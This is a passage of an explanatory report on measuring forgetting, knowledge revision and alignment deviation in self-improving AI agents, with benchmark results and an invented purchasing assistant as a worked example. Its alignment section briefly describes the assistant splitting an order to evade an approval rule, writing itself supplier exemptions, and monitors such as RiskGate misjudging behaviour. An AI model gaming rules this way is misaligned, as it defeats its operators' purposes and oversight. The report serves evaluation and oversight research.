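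The company can reduce this risk by writing several equivalent versions of an import anchor, with the same procedure but different suppliers, products and prices, and using a new one at each checkpoint. However, one version may be easier than another, which brings back the problem that anchors should solve. To prevent this, the company can test all versions on the starting agent and rotate them across runs so that each appears equally often at each checkpoint.

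Anchors also become less reliable if the governor uses them to select updates. If it accepts only edits that raise the anchor score, the score will tend to rise even when the agent is no better at other tasks. This can happen without any cheating, because the best-scoring of several candidate edits is often partly lucky. Lin and colleagues compared the tests that an updating system used to choose edits with separate tests on unseen tasks. The two agreed in only 56.9 percent of cases, and in 55.8 percent when safeguards against harmful edits were added. The safeguards made the system accept fewer edits, but it did not judge them more accurately. They halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but also led the system to miss a better candidate in 16.5 percent of cases.

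The governor therefore needs its own validation tasks, and the experimenter should keep the anchors hidden from it. As a further check, the experimenter can seal an equivalent set of anchors, so that the agent, the governor and the developers see neither the tasks nor the results until the experiment ends. If scores rise on the ordinary anchors but stay flat on the sealed set, the agent, the governor or the developers have probably been selecting on the ordinary anchors.

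An anchor can also become too easy. Once an agent passes all ten import anchors, its score cannot rise any further, even if the agent improves. Easy anchors are still useful for detecting forgetting, because an agent can only forget how to do tasks it could once do. The set should therefore include tasks that the starting agent passes and tasks that it fails. When the experimenter adds harder anchors, the old ones should stay for a while so that the two sets overlap. According to Rothman, Zwick and colleagues similarly recommended that new questions on the American reading tests count toward long-term trends only after they have been used in two consecutive assessments.

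### Three groups of anchors

A change in the environment can make an anchor's correct answer wrong, so the experimenter needs to sort the anchors into three groups after each change. The table uses the invented change to the customs form, which now needs a product code, as its example.

| Group | Invented example | Meaning of a new failure |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Calculate the duty on an import | Forgetting |
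| Changed answer | File a customs form | Failed revision, if the assistant still files the old form |
| No longer meaningful | File a customs form for a product that has no code | None, so the company retires the anchor |

The experimenter can do most of this sorting before the run by trying a known correct solution to each anchor in both versions of the simulation. If the old solution still works, the anchor is still valid. If it fails but a different solution works, the answer has changed. If no solution works, the anchor's score is no longer meaningful. Conduct anchors need the same check. If the limit for orders without approval fell from $1,000 to $500, a $700 order would now need approval, while a $1,200 order would need it under either limit.

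Suppose the form change leaves 24 of the company's 30 skill anchors valid, changes the correct answer to four and makes two meaningless. Just before the change, the assistant passes 20 of the 24 and all four of the others. At the next checkpoint, it might still pass 20 of the 24 but none of the four, because it keeps filing the old form. Or it might pass all four but only 16 of the 24. It scores 20 out of 28 either way, but the company would need to fix different faults. In the first case, the assistant has forgotten nothing but failed to revise what it learned before the change. In the second, it has revised successfully but forgotten other things that were still valid.

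The two faults can have opposite causes. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) examines agents that can store up to 30 skills. It attributes their loss of ability mainly to new skills overwriting old ones, an effect particularly visible in the domains the agents met first. An agent that overwrites freely may adopt a new form quickly but lose its procedure for returns, while one that protects every stored skill may keep both that procedure and the obsolete form.

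An assistant can answer a changed anchor wrongly for reasons other than a failure to revise. It may not have filed a form under the new rule yet, so it has had no chance to discover the rule. It may also file a form that is wrong under both the old and new rules, so the records should contain the answer as well as the score.

### Forgetting and revision in simulated trading

EvoPathBench, Lin and colleagues' benchmark released in September 2026, measures forgetting and revision in separate streams. Its agents trade in a simulated market based on public trading data from the Binance exchange. The language model and tools stay fixed, and most agents learn by changing a saved artifact, such as a memory or a skill document. Each of the six task families is built around one feature of the market, such as a steady trend, sudden price jumps or high trading costs. Prices move independently of the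 agent in some streams, while in others the agent trades against five fixed opponents and its orders affect later prices. An episode's score is the return on the agent's starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting its wealth fall too far below its peak.

Each of the 1,800 streams contains five learning episodes. The experimenters test a frozen copy of the artifact before the first episode and after each one, which gives six checkpoints, K₀ to K₅. The streams follow three templates, with 600 streams for each:

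- In accumulation, all five episodes come from one family. At K₅, the agent faces new episodes from that family, some similar to what it has seen and some with a different presentation or different opponents.
- In interference, two episodes from one family come first, followed by three from other families. The agent attempts the same retention episode at K₂ and K₅.
- In reversal, three episodes follow one market rule and two follow the opposite rule. The agent attempts the same episode under the new rule at K₃, before it has seen any evidence of the change, and again at K₄ and K₅.

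Two comparisons help to explain a change in score. The first is with a paired frozen agent, which is the same agent with learning switched off, run through the same stream. The second is with the artifact off: the experimenters test the learning agent again without access to what it has saved. If Y is the score on the same episode at the same checkpoint, then

evolution gain = average of (Y_learning − Y_frozen),

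artifact effect = average of (Y_learning − Y_off).

A positive gain with no artifact effect would be a reason to doubt that the saved material was responsible.

The study compared nine methods with the frozen agent, using Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. SkillBoost, which drafts several revisions of a skill document and tests them before saving one, did best on new episodes. It gained 1.597 on similar episodes and 0.537 on the more different ones, with an artifact effect of 1.238. Lin and colleagues also developed SkillBoost, so an independent replication would be valuable. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to one document, gained 0.763 on similar episodes but scored 0.273 below the frozen agent on the more different ones. Its artifact effect was −0.032, so its saved document made no measurable contribution overall.

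For retention, the benchmark counts only falls in the score:

L = max(0, Y₂ − Y₅),

where Y₂ and Y₅ are the scores at K₂ and K₅. It reports the average of L and also the average over the worst 10 percent of cases. The second figure matters because an agent that loses 1 point on every path has the same average loss as one that loses 10 points on a tenth of its paths and nothing on the rest. Only the second agent has a serious problem in its worst cases. The table gives the results for the frozen agent and three of the learning methods.

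| Agent | Paths with a loss | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 23.6% | 0.926 | 7.461 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 1.454 | 12.666 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 0.719 | 5.799 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 0.264 | 2.356 |

The frozen agent cannot forget, because it keeps nothing between episodes. Its losses arise because the model makes different trades when it repeats the same episode. Since L ignores gains, these random differences do not cancel out, so the benchmark subtracts the frozen agent's losses from those of each method. Of the nine methods, only SkillOpt has a higher average loss than the frozen agent. Its losses are slightly less frequent than the frozen agent's but much larger.

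Lin and colleagues conclude that retention losses are concentrated in a minority of paths. The data support this, but the worst tenth of cases account for about 81 percent of the frozen agent's total loss as well as roughly 87 percent of SkillOpt's. Because the frozen agent does not learn, some of the concentration seems to come from the trading task itself. The size of SkillOpt's worst losses compared with the frozen agent's is stronger evidence of forgetting.

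No method revised its rules reliably, and none of the revision effects was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A method that stores a rule after a single supporting episode gained the most by K₅, improving 0.716 relative to the frozen agent. Much of that gain was recovery from a poor start, because the method went from 0.628 below the frozen agent at K₃ to 0.088 above it at K₅. SkillBoost rose from −0.283 to 0.383 after one episode under the new rule, then fell to 0.001 after the second.

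One case from the study shows how a governor can block a necessary revision. The market rule had just changed, and SkillBoost was testing candidate documents on both earlier tasks and a new one. Candidate B raised the score on the new task by 12.141 and lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.936. Candidate C gained 5.292 on earlier tasks and lost 8.924 on the new one. SkillBoost rejects any candidate that does worse on 25 percent or more of its validation tasks, so it rejected both. Without that limit, it would have chosen C, which had the higher overall average but the worse result under the current rule. The earlier tasks were still scored under the old rule, so a lower score on them could have been a sign of correct revision. A governor that tests edits on past tasks needs to sort those tasks into the same three groups as the anchors.

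The benchmark covers only trading and only five learning episodes per stream. Its rankings also depend on the order of the episodes, since reversing them swapped the positions of SkillOpt and SkillBoost.

### What agents rewrite after a silent change

Like a fixed set of tasks, a fixed set of facts can serve as a reference point. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in ReScopeBench, released in November 2026. After every task, a language model reads everything the agent has saved and checks it against a list of correct statements about the environment. The experimenters update this list with each change. The agent never sees the list, so testing does not reveal the answers.

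The benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, including railway ticketing, medical appointments and a data warehouse. Each application has one stream of 16, 24 or 32 tasks with one to three unannounced changes, and there are 26 changes in total. The changes affect rules, the location of resources, permissions, the availability of items such as seats, or the tools needed to complete a job. Each change makes some saved knowledge obsolete and leaves other knowledge valid. For example, a delivery folder may get a new identifier while the delivery policy stays the same. Limits on tool use keep the agent from rediscovering everything for each task. Every model works through each stream twice, once keeping its saved experience and once losing it after every task.

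Huang and colleagues tested 20 models. The best, Gemini-4-Argon, averaged 81.12 out of 100 with its experience and 25.86 without it. With experience, it scored only 50.37 on the first task affected by each change. After that task, it recorded 37.63 percent of the required updates, the most of any model. GPT-6 Astra recorded 29.37 percent and ranked tenth, but came second on a measure of how soon an agent's notes are fully correct.

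The 37.63 percent reflects more than failed revision, because it includes facts that the agent had never recorded and because the first affected task may not reveal everything that has changed. To isolate revision, Huang and colleagues selected 487 cases in which an agent had correctly recorded all the facts that were about to change and at least one that would stay the same. Each case combines a model, a group of related facts and a change.

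| Task after the change | Changed facts recorded correctly | Still-valid facts recorded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21.47% | 89.05% |
| Second | 43.07% | 88.07% |
| Third | 59.40% | 90.38% |
| Fourth | 64.63% | 91.07% |

Agents in these cases kept most of the information that was still true but were slower to replace what was outdated. This does not necessarily mean that they ignored the evidence, since they may not have seen it yet. In a file-management application, the group followed 122 pairs of a model and a changed fact. After the first affected task, 101 pairs had no record of the agent looking up the new value. By the fourth task, agents had seen the new value in 118 pairs, but their notes were still wrong or incomplete in 26. In 12 of these, the agent had never recorded the new value correctly, and in the other 14 it had recorded the value correctly but later lost it. One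 model wrote the new identifiers in its memory but left conflicting old ones in a skill.

The figures for still-valid facts need similar care. By design, all of these facts were correct just before the change, so the score starts at 100 percent. Some of the immediate drop to 89 percent could come from inconsistent judging rather than forgetting, much as a task in *Arctic-SWE* can leave training after a lucky streak. Scores are stable over the next three tasks, which fits this explanation but does not rule out a real loss at the moment of revision. Huang and colleagues also exclude from the 487 cases changes in which old facts have no direct replacement, such as one group of train services giving way to a different group, instead of counting them as failures. These changes belong with the anchors that are no longer meaningful.

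Each model completed only one stream per application and condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the 20 models under test, although the experimenters removed information that identified which model produced each set of notes. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with it on about 99 percent of decisions. Both judges come from OpenAI and used the same scoring instructions, so they may share errors. Huang and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence of consistency rather than accuracy. Estimating the judge's error rate would require an independent check.

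Correct notes also do not guarantee correct work. In one task from a clinical records application, four models had all saved the information needed to correct four forms. GPT-5.4 used most of its budget rechecking records and corrected one form. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 skipped the checks and corrected all four. At each checkpoint, the invented purchasing company should therefore read the assistant's notes and give it the anchor tasks. If the notes mention the product code but the assistant leaves it off the form, it has revised its knowledge but failed to use it.

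## How is forgetting measured?

Measuring forgetting requires at least two scores on the same kind of task, one from soon after the agent learned it and one from later, while the task is still valid. Researchers usually collect these scores in a table and summarize it in a few numbers. The summaries differ in which scores they compare, so the choice of summary can change both the measured amount of forgetting and the ranking of the agents.

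### The accuracy matrix

Each entry A[t,k] of an accuracy matrix is the agent's score at checkpoint t on task family k. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) uses such a matrix for classifiers, with one row for each task the model has finished. It suggests testing more often to see how quickly the model learns. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, applied the idea to language-model agents and included scores from before any learning.

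The table gives new invented results for the purchasing assistant at the checkpoints between blocks. The scores are percentages averaged over many runs. They count only anchors whose correct answers never change, so an outdated customs form does not lower them.

| Family | Start | After task 50 | After task 100 | After task 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic orders (tasks 1–50) | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
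| Imports (tasks 51–100) | 50 | 48 | 66 | 62 |
| Returns (tasks 101–150) | 55 | 53 | 51 | 69 |

Chen and colleagues summarize a matrix like this in six numbers. Let bₖ be the starting score on family k, let startₖ and endₖ be the checkpoints at the beginning and end of that family's training block, and let T be the end of the stream.

- Terminal advantage is A[T,k] − bₖ, averaged over families.
- Average advantage is A[t,k] − bₖ, averaged over families and over all checkpoints after the start.
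- Plasticity is A[endₖ,k] − bₖ, averaged over families.
- Post-block forgetting is max(0, A[endₖ,k] − A[T,k]), averaged over families.
- Pre-block interference is max(0, bₖ − A[t,k]), averaged over the checkpoints from the first one after the start up to startₖ, and then over families.
- Stability is −(forgetting + interference).

| Measure | Calculation for the invented assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
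| Terminal advantage | (4 + 12 + 14) / 3 | 10.0 |
| Average advantage | (26 + 26 + 8) / 9 | 6.7 |
| Plasticity | (14 + 16 + 14) / 3 | 14.7 |
| Forgetting | (10 + 4 + 0) / 3 | 4.7 |
| Interference | (0 + 2 + 3) / 3 | 1.7 |
| Stability | −(14 + 5) / 3 | −6.3 |

Terminal advantage leaves out how the assistant reached its final scores. The assistant gained 14.7 points on average by the end of each family's block and later lost 4.7 of them. An assistant that gained 10 points and lost none would have the same terminal advantage, but the company would need to improve that assistant's learning rather than its memory.

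Average advantage covers the whole path but depends on the order of the blocks. The assistant gained 14 points on domestic orders by the end of their block and 14 on returns by the end of theirs, but domestic orders contribute 26 to the sum and returns only 8, because the assistant practiced returns last. Plasticity can misstate the gain within a block because it is measured from the start of the stream. The score on returns fell from 55 to 51 before their block began, so the assistant gained 18 points during the block, not 14.

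Forgetting and interference cannot fall below zero for any family, so an improvement on one family never offsets a loss on another. The last family cannot show forgetting because the stream ends with its block, but it still counts in the average. Dividing by only the two families that could show forgetting gives 7.0 instead of 4.7. This dilution is greatest in short streams, which makes streams of different lengths hard to compare. The scores also depend on small details of the definition. For example, leaving out the checkpoint at the start of each block would lower interference from 1.7 to 0.7.

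### Backward and forward transfer

Earlier work on continual learning uses the term "transfer" for these effects. Backward transfer is the effect of new learning on earlier tasks, and forward transfer is its effect on later tasks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory*, backward transfer is the average of A[T,k] − A[endₖ,k] over every family except the last, and a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Post-block forgetting reverses the sign, ignores gains and divides by the total number of families, including the last.

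*Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines forward transfer as the score on a family just before its block begins, minus the score of an untrained or reference model. Interference is closely related, but it counts only harm and may cover several checkpoints. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malicious code analysis, uses different formulas for backward and forward transfer. Its backward transfer averages over all later checkpoints instead of using only the last, and its forward transfer averages the scores before training without subtracting a baseline. The table applies all four formulas to the invented assistant.

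| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, final checkpoint only | *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* | −7.0 |
| Backward transfer, all later checkpoints | *FreeMOCA* | −6.7 |
| Forward transfer, baseline subtracted | *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* | −3.0 |
| Forward transfer, no baseline | *FreeMOCA* | 50.7 |

The assistant had become slightly worse at the work it had not yet practiced, but someone who compared the two forward-transfer figures without checking the formulas might take 50.7 for a very large benefit. Pan and colleagues list several reference points that benchmarks use to measure forgetting, including the best score so far, the score at the end of training on the task, and the score before training. They also warn against treating different versions of forward transfer as the same measure. Publishing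 the whole matrix solves much of this problem, because readers can then calculate whichever version they need.

### False forgetting

A measure that counts only falls will find forgetting in an agent that has forgotten nothing. Suppose the agent's true ability stays the same, and its earlier score X and later score Y have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. The measured forgetting is max(0, X − Y), which is zero half the time and positive otherwise. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2·s, and the average of its positive part is

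√2·s / √(2π) = s / √π ≈ 0.56s.

With 50 freshly drawn tasks and a true success rate of 70 percent, s = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The expected false forgetting is therefore about 3.7 points per family. In a stream of three families, two of which can show forgetting, this adds about 2.4 points to the average. If the purchasing assistant's scores had come from a single run with 50 fresh tasks per family, chance could account for about half of its 4.7 points.

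Using the best past score as the reference makes this worse, because the best of three equally noisy scores is on average 0.85s too high. In the same example, this bias adds about 5.5 points of false forgetting per family, even if the formula allows negative values.

One remedy is to keep the sign of each difference, so that random rises and falls cancel on average. Real losses and gains can also cancel, so the results for each family still matter. Another remedy is to use the same tasks at both checkpoints and run more rollouts (complete attempts) of each. With eight rollouts of each of 50 fixed tasks, a 70 percent success rate has a standard error of at most 2.3 points, and the expected false forgetting is at most 1.3 points. Extra rollouts help less if the tasks are new each time, since one set may be harder than the other.

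A control can estimate the false forgetting directly. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) describes an early version of this approach for image classifiers. The experimenters copied a network before training and gave the copy shuffled versions of the original's updates. These updates had similar statistics but no longer taught the task, so the copy's losses gave an estimate of forgetting by chance. For a self-governing agent, the paired frozen agent can serve as the control, as it does in EvoPathBench.

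Subtracting the frozen agent's loss works well when the learning agent has forgotten little, but it can overcorrect when the real loss is large. Suppose the true loss in the 50-task example is 10 points. Few tasks would then show a measured gain, so counting only falls gives an average loss of about 10.6. Subtracting the frozen agent's 3.7 would leave about 7, which is 3 points too low. Comparing the signed changes of the two agents avoids this error.

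Averages can also hide changes in which tasks the agent can do. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to each question before and after further training. They counted changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as backward transfer. The invented assistant's 10-point fall on domestic orders could mean that it lost 10 percent of the tasks and gained none, or that it lost 25 percent and gained 15. Chance also affects these counts. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training would appear to forget 25 percent of them, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the changes that guessing would cause. Agents can rarely complete a whole task by guessing, but their success varies between attempts, so a single failure does not show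 that they have lost the ability.

### Three methods on four streams

In a study that Mila and Google DeepMind released in October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested three ways for an agent to learn through its harness while the underlying model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stayed frozen. ReasoningBank turns finished tasks into memory items and gives the agent the most similar item when a new task arrives. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit the instructions, memory, skills and control code, with a simple governor that accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks from the current block.

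Each of the four streams changes the work in a different way:

- In topic drift, the agent answers questions by querying three databases in turn.
- In workflow drift, it first handles requests with missing details, where it should ask the user for them, and then complete requests, where unnecessary questions count against it.
- In domain drift, it moves from simulated science experiments to complete tool-use requests and then to a database.
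- In compound drift, it works on two databases, then on requests with missing details, then on complete requests.

Each block had 50 training tasks, and the agent was not told when a new block began. After each task, it learned only whether it had succeeded. At the end of each block, the experimenters froze the harness and tested it on every family in the stream, using 50 held-out tasks per family (90 for the science experiments) and eight rollouts per task. The table gives the averages over the four streams, in percentage points.

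| Method | Terminal advantage | Average advantage | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +2.0 | 3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | +3.7 | +3.1 | 6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +1.8 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

All three methods helped on average, but they brought almost no benefit under topic drift, where the terminal advantages were +0.3 for ReasoningBank, −1.7 for GEPA and −1.5 for Meta-Harness. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA learned the most in every stream and was the least stable on average, while ReasoningBank learned about half as much and was the most stable.

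Meta-Harness fits this pattern less well, because it was slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both measures. It seemed very stable, scoring −0.3 under topic drift and −0.5 under workflow drift, but its validation check had rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When the experimenters removed the check, stability fell to −3.1 and −5.5.

Some of the apparent instability is probably noise. The same starting harness's scores on the same family differed by up to 2.1 points between streams. If all the held-out tasks in a family were equally hard, a harness that never changed would still have an average stability of about −1.7, because both parts of the measure count only losses. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Still, the difference between ReasoningBank and Meta-Harness is too small to rank them on stability, especially without a reported spread over repeated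 runs, though GEPA's −4.3 is harder to attribute to chance.

The measures also create part of the trade-off. Plasticity and forgetting both depend on the score at the end of a block, so a lucky score there raises both. How much an agent has learned also limits how much it can forget.

Changes in the agents' instructions and behavior are stronger evidence that the interference is real. In compound drift, two blocks of database work lowered GEPA's score on requests with missing details by 6.8 points before it had practiced any such requests. By then, its instructions required the agent to explore databases and test commands, which encouraged it to look things up instead of asking the user. In domain drift, the science experiments lowered GEPA's score on complete requests by 5.5 points.

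Later rules also displaced earlier ones. Under topic drift, GEPA's rules for the first database took up all of its strategy text after the first block, 75 percent after the second and 40 percent after the third. Its advantage on that database fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then to −2.0. In domain drift, GEPA happened to add new sections while keeping the old ones word for word, and it showed no forgetting. But it did not reliably preserve old sections. In compound drift, it condensed seven sections on databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and its 4-point gain on the second database disappeared.

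The clearest reversal came in workflow drift, where the two kinds of request look alike but need opposite behavior. GEPA's agent asked for clarification in 29.8 percent of its attempts at requests with missing details after the first block, but in only 11.2 percent after the second. Its advantage on these requests fell from 15.5 points to 2.5. The agent may have treated the new block as a rule change that called for revision. But requests with missing details still required a question, so the drop counts as forgetting.

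ReasoningBank lost 8 points on the same requests, although its earlier memories were still stored. Its similarity measure could not distinguish complete requests from those with missing details, and by the end 52 percent of attempts at the incomplete requests retrieved a memory from a complete one. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may fail to produce knowledge it still has. A falling score alone therefore does not show whether the agent has lost what it learned or can no longer find it. An experimenter could check by giving the agent the relevant memory directly and testing it again.

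Mixing the families did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues drew all four families of the compound stream at random throughout, GEPA's terminal advantage fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, as rules for the different families competed for space in one text. ReasoningBank's advantage fell from 2.8 to 2.3, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9.

Other evidence suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* compares ordinary self-evolution with a version that discourages changes to behavior that worked before. In both versions, GPT-5.1 rewrote a workflow built for simple tasks to adapt it to complex ones. The second version ended with higher scores on both simple tasks (52.8 against 41.8 percent) and complex ones (33.4 against 23.9 percent). However, these scores are for the final workflows only, so they do not show how far either one fell from its starting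 score.

### Losing the ability to learn

An agent may keep its old skills and still lose the ability to acquire new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) proposed separate measures for forgetting and for "intransigence," a model's inability to update its knowledge. An agent whose governor rejects every update would forget nothing but be completely intransigent, even if its update rule were excellent.

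The plasticity score alone cannot reveal this loss, because gains may shrink over a stream either because the agent is learning less well or because the later families are harder. Comparing the agent with a fresh one trained only on the later family helps tell these causes apart. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) makes this comparison for image classifiers and calls the difference forward transfer, yet another meaning of that term.

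Suppose a fresh copy of the invented assistant practices the same 50 returns and rises from 55 to 75 percent. The experienced assistant reached 69 percent, 6 points lower, because it started 4 points lower, at 51, and gained 18 points instead of 20. Only the 2-point difference in gain suggests a weaker ability to learn, and that difference could easily be noise.

Final scores also leave out how quickly an agent learns. The area under the learning curve captures this by averaging the score over the whole training block. Let a be this average for the experienced agent and a₀ the average for a fresh one, with scores between 0 and 1. A common version of forward transfer is then

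(a − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

If the fresh agent averages 0.5 and the experienced one 0.6, forward transfer is 0.2. If the fresh agent averages 0.9 and the experienced one 0.8, it is −1.0. The agents differ by 0.1 in both cases, but the difference counts five times as much when the fresh agent is close to a perfect score.

In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) used this measure on ten modes of the video game Space Invaders. One agent trained a single network on each mode in turn. Another did the same but saved a copy after each mode, so that it could not forget. The agent with saved copies had a final average success rate of 0.99, against 0.44 for the other. Forgetting explains this difference, because both agents had a forward transfer of 0.73, meaning that they learned new modes equally well.

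Malagón and colleagues also tested PackNet on a set of robot-arm tasks. PackNet protects the parts of a network used for earlier tasks. Its forward transfer was −0.67, so on average it learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network. This is what we would expect if protecting old skills made new ones harder to learn, but the standard deviation was 1.38, so the evidence is weak.

### Drops, recovery and the choice of reference

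The area under the curve can also measure how well an agent copes with a change in its environment. In their study of drift, Wang and colleagues divided each method's area by that of soft actor-critic in a steady environment, which gave every method the same reference. They also calculated a drop ratio, which compares each method with itself:

drop ratio = 1 − (area under drift) / (area in the steady environment).

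These two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The table compares two methods on simulated robots after abrupt changes. The first is proximal policy optimization, and the second is soft actor-critic with an addition by Wang and colleagues that adjusts random exploration as prediction errors change.

| Method | Area, steady | Area, abrupt changes | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with adaptive exploration | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
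| Proximal policy optimization | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

When the environment changed abruptly, soft actor-critic with adaptive exploration had about a third more area, but it had the larger drop ratio because it did much better in the steady environment. An operator who expects abrupt changes would still prefer it.

Wang and colleagues also measured recovery time, the number of steps from a change until performance first returns to its earlier level. Across the five robot tasks, it averaged about 6.5 percent of the run for soft actor-critic with adaptive exploration and 10.1 percent for proximal policy optimization. This measure also compares each agent with itself, so an agent that performed poorly before the change has an easier target. A noisy score may reach the target briefly by luck, so requiring several good results in a row is safer. If an agent never recovers, the experimenter should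 report that separately, because leaving it out would make the average recovery look faster.

The choice of reference affects the ranking in Chen and colleagues' study in the same way. GEPA lost more than ReasoningBank when measured from the end of each block, but it finished further above the starting agent, by 3.7 points against 2.5. ReasoningBank kept about 76 percent of its gains and GEPA about 60 percent. A company choosing between the two for this kind of work would care most about the final scores, while a developer trying to improve GEPA would look at where it lost the other 40 percent.

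## How is deviation from alignment measured?

Alignment deviation is the change in how often or how badly an agent breaks a stated set of rules, relative to a stated reference. The reference can be the agent's earlier behavior, a written rule set, or the intentions of the people responsible for the agent, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a purchasing assistant is required to get approval for orders above $1,000. It used to send some of these orders without approval but now always asks, so it has moved away from its earlier behavior and closer to the written rule. If it then splits a $1,600 purchase into two $800 orders, it follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose.

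The company cares most about its intentions, but someone has to interpret them before an agent can be scored against them. Written rules are easier to score against, and the company can close the gaps it foresees, for example by specifying before the experiment that split orders count as one. Earlier behavior is the easiest reference to record because it requires no judgment about right and wrong, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a change was good or bad.

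### Distance from earlier behavior

A standard measure of distance between two patterns of behavior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q(a) be the share of cases in which the agent took action a during a reference period, and P(a) the share now. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)].

The divergence is zero when the two patterns are identical and positive otherwise. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses this measure in RiskGate, a proposed governance system that tracks an agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes and treats a growing divergence as a sign of risk. The paper presents the theory and design but leaves quantitative testing to later work.

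A rise in divergence is a reasonable cause for human review, but it is a poor measure of misconduct. The table shows three hypothetical changes in how often the assistant sends a large order without approval.

| Before | After | Change in conduct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | Better | 0.041 |
| 4% | 8% | Worse | 0.016 |
| 40% | 40% | Always bad | 0 |

Divergence is largest for the assistant that stops breaking the rule and zero for the one that always broke it. RiskGate can tighten its limits automatically but needs a human operator to loosen them, so an improvement in behavior could lead it to restrict the agent further.

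The divergence also changes with the mix of work. When the stream moves from domestic orders to imports, the assistant uses the customs tool more often, even if it handles each type of order as before. Calculating the divergence for the paired frozen agent too would show how much of the change comes from the work. The formula also gives infinity if the agent does something that never occurred in the reference period, so practical versions add a small count to every possible action.

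### Counting broken rules

A more direct measure is how often the agent breaks a rule on the conduct anchors. If L is the learning agent's violation rate and F is the paired frozen agent's, then

deviation due to learning = (L_end − L_start) − (F_end − F_start).

In the invented experiment, both agents start at 4 percent. The frozen agent ends at 5 percent and the learner at 17 percent. The learner's rate rises by 13 points, but the frozen agent's rate rises by 1 point without any learning, so 12 points are attributed to learning. The frozen agent's rate can rise because both agents attempt the anchors in the current version of the simulated world. For example, after the customs form changes, the frozen agent may sometimes resubmit a rejected order without renewing its approval.

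These rates are averages over many runs, since a single run of ten anchors can only give multiples of 10 percent. The 12 points also include the effect of anything the assistant learned because the environment changed, so the same assistant might deviate more or less in a different stream.

Separate rates for each rule show where the problem lies. Suppose the company has five anchors for each of its two rules.

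| Rule | Start | Frozen agent, end | Learner, end | Due to learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get approval above $1,000 | 6% | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Keep quotes confidential | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Both | 4% | 5% | 17% | 12 points |

Nearly all of the deviation concerns approvals, so the company would start by searching the assistant's notes for anything about when approval is necessary.

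An unapproved order for $1,050 and one for $40,000 each count as one violation, but they do not do equal harm. The company should therefore sort violations into severity classes before the run and report a rate for each class. A single weighted score is less useful, because ten minor violations could add up to the same total as one disastrous one. The company should also report how much work the assistant completed, since an assistant that places no orders never breaks the approval rule. The records should separate attempted violations from completed ones, because a governor may stop an order that the assistant tried to send.

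### When the rules legitimately change

A company may change its rules during a run, so an action can be a violation in one week and acceptable in another. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give a definition that allows for this. Each task τ has its own cost functions, which measure violations, and its own limits. For every rule j, the agent must satisfy

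expected cost of rule j in task τ ≤ dⱼ(τ),

where dⱼ(τ) is the limit for that rule in that task. The condition covers earlier tasks as well as the current one, and each task keeps its own rules. Their experiments hold the rules constant, however, so they do not test how agents cope with a new one.

If the purchasing company lowers its approval limit from $1,000 to $500 and announces the change on a policy page, how to interpret an error depends on the size of the order.

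| Invented order | Approval needed before | Approval needed after | Meaning of an error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | Yes | Yes | The assistant broke a rule that still applies |
| $700 | No | Yes | The assistant did not adopt the new limit |
| $300 | No | No | The assistant asked for approval unnecessarily |

If the learner starts sending more $1,200 orders without approval, averaging them with the $700 orders could hide this serious problem. A frozen agent that never looks at the policy page will send every $700 order without approval, while the learner may soon get most of them right. That improvement could outweigh the rise in unapproved $1,200 orders and make the learner appear better behaved overall.

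The scorer also needs a dated list of rules that only the company can change. If the assistant's own notes exempt familiar suppliers from approval, that exemption is not a legitimate rule change. A scorer that used the assistant's current instructions as its rules would miss the deviation.

### Conduct before and after learning

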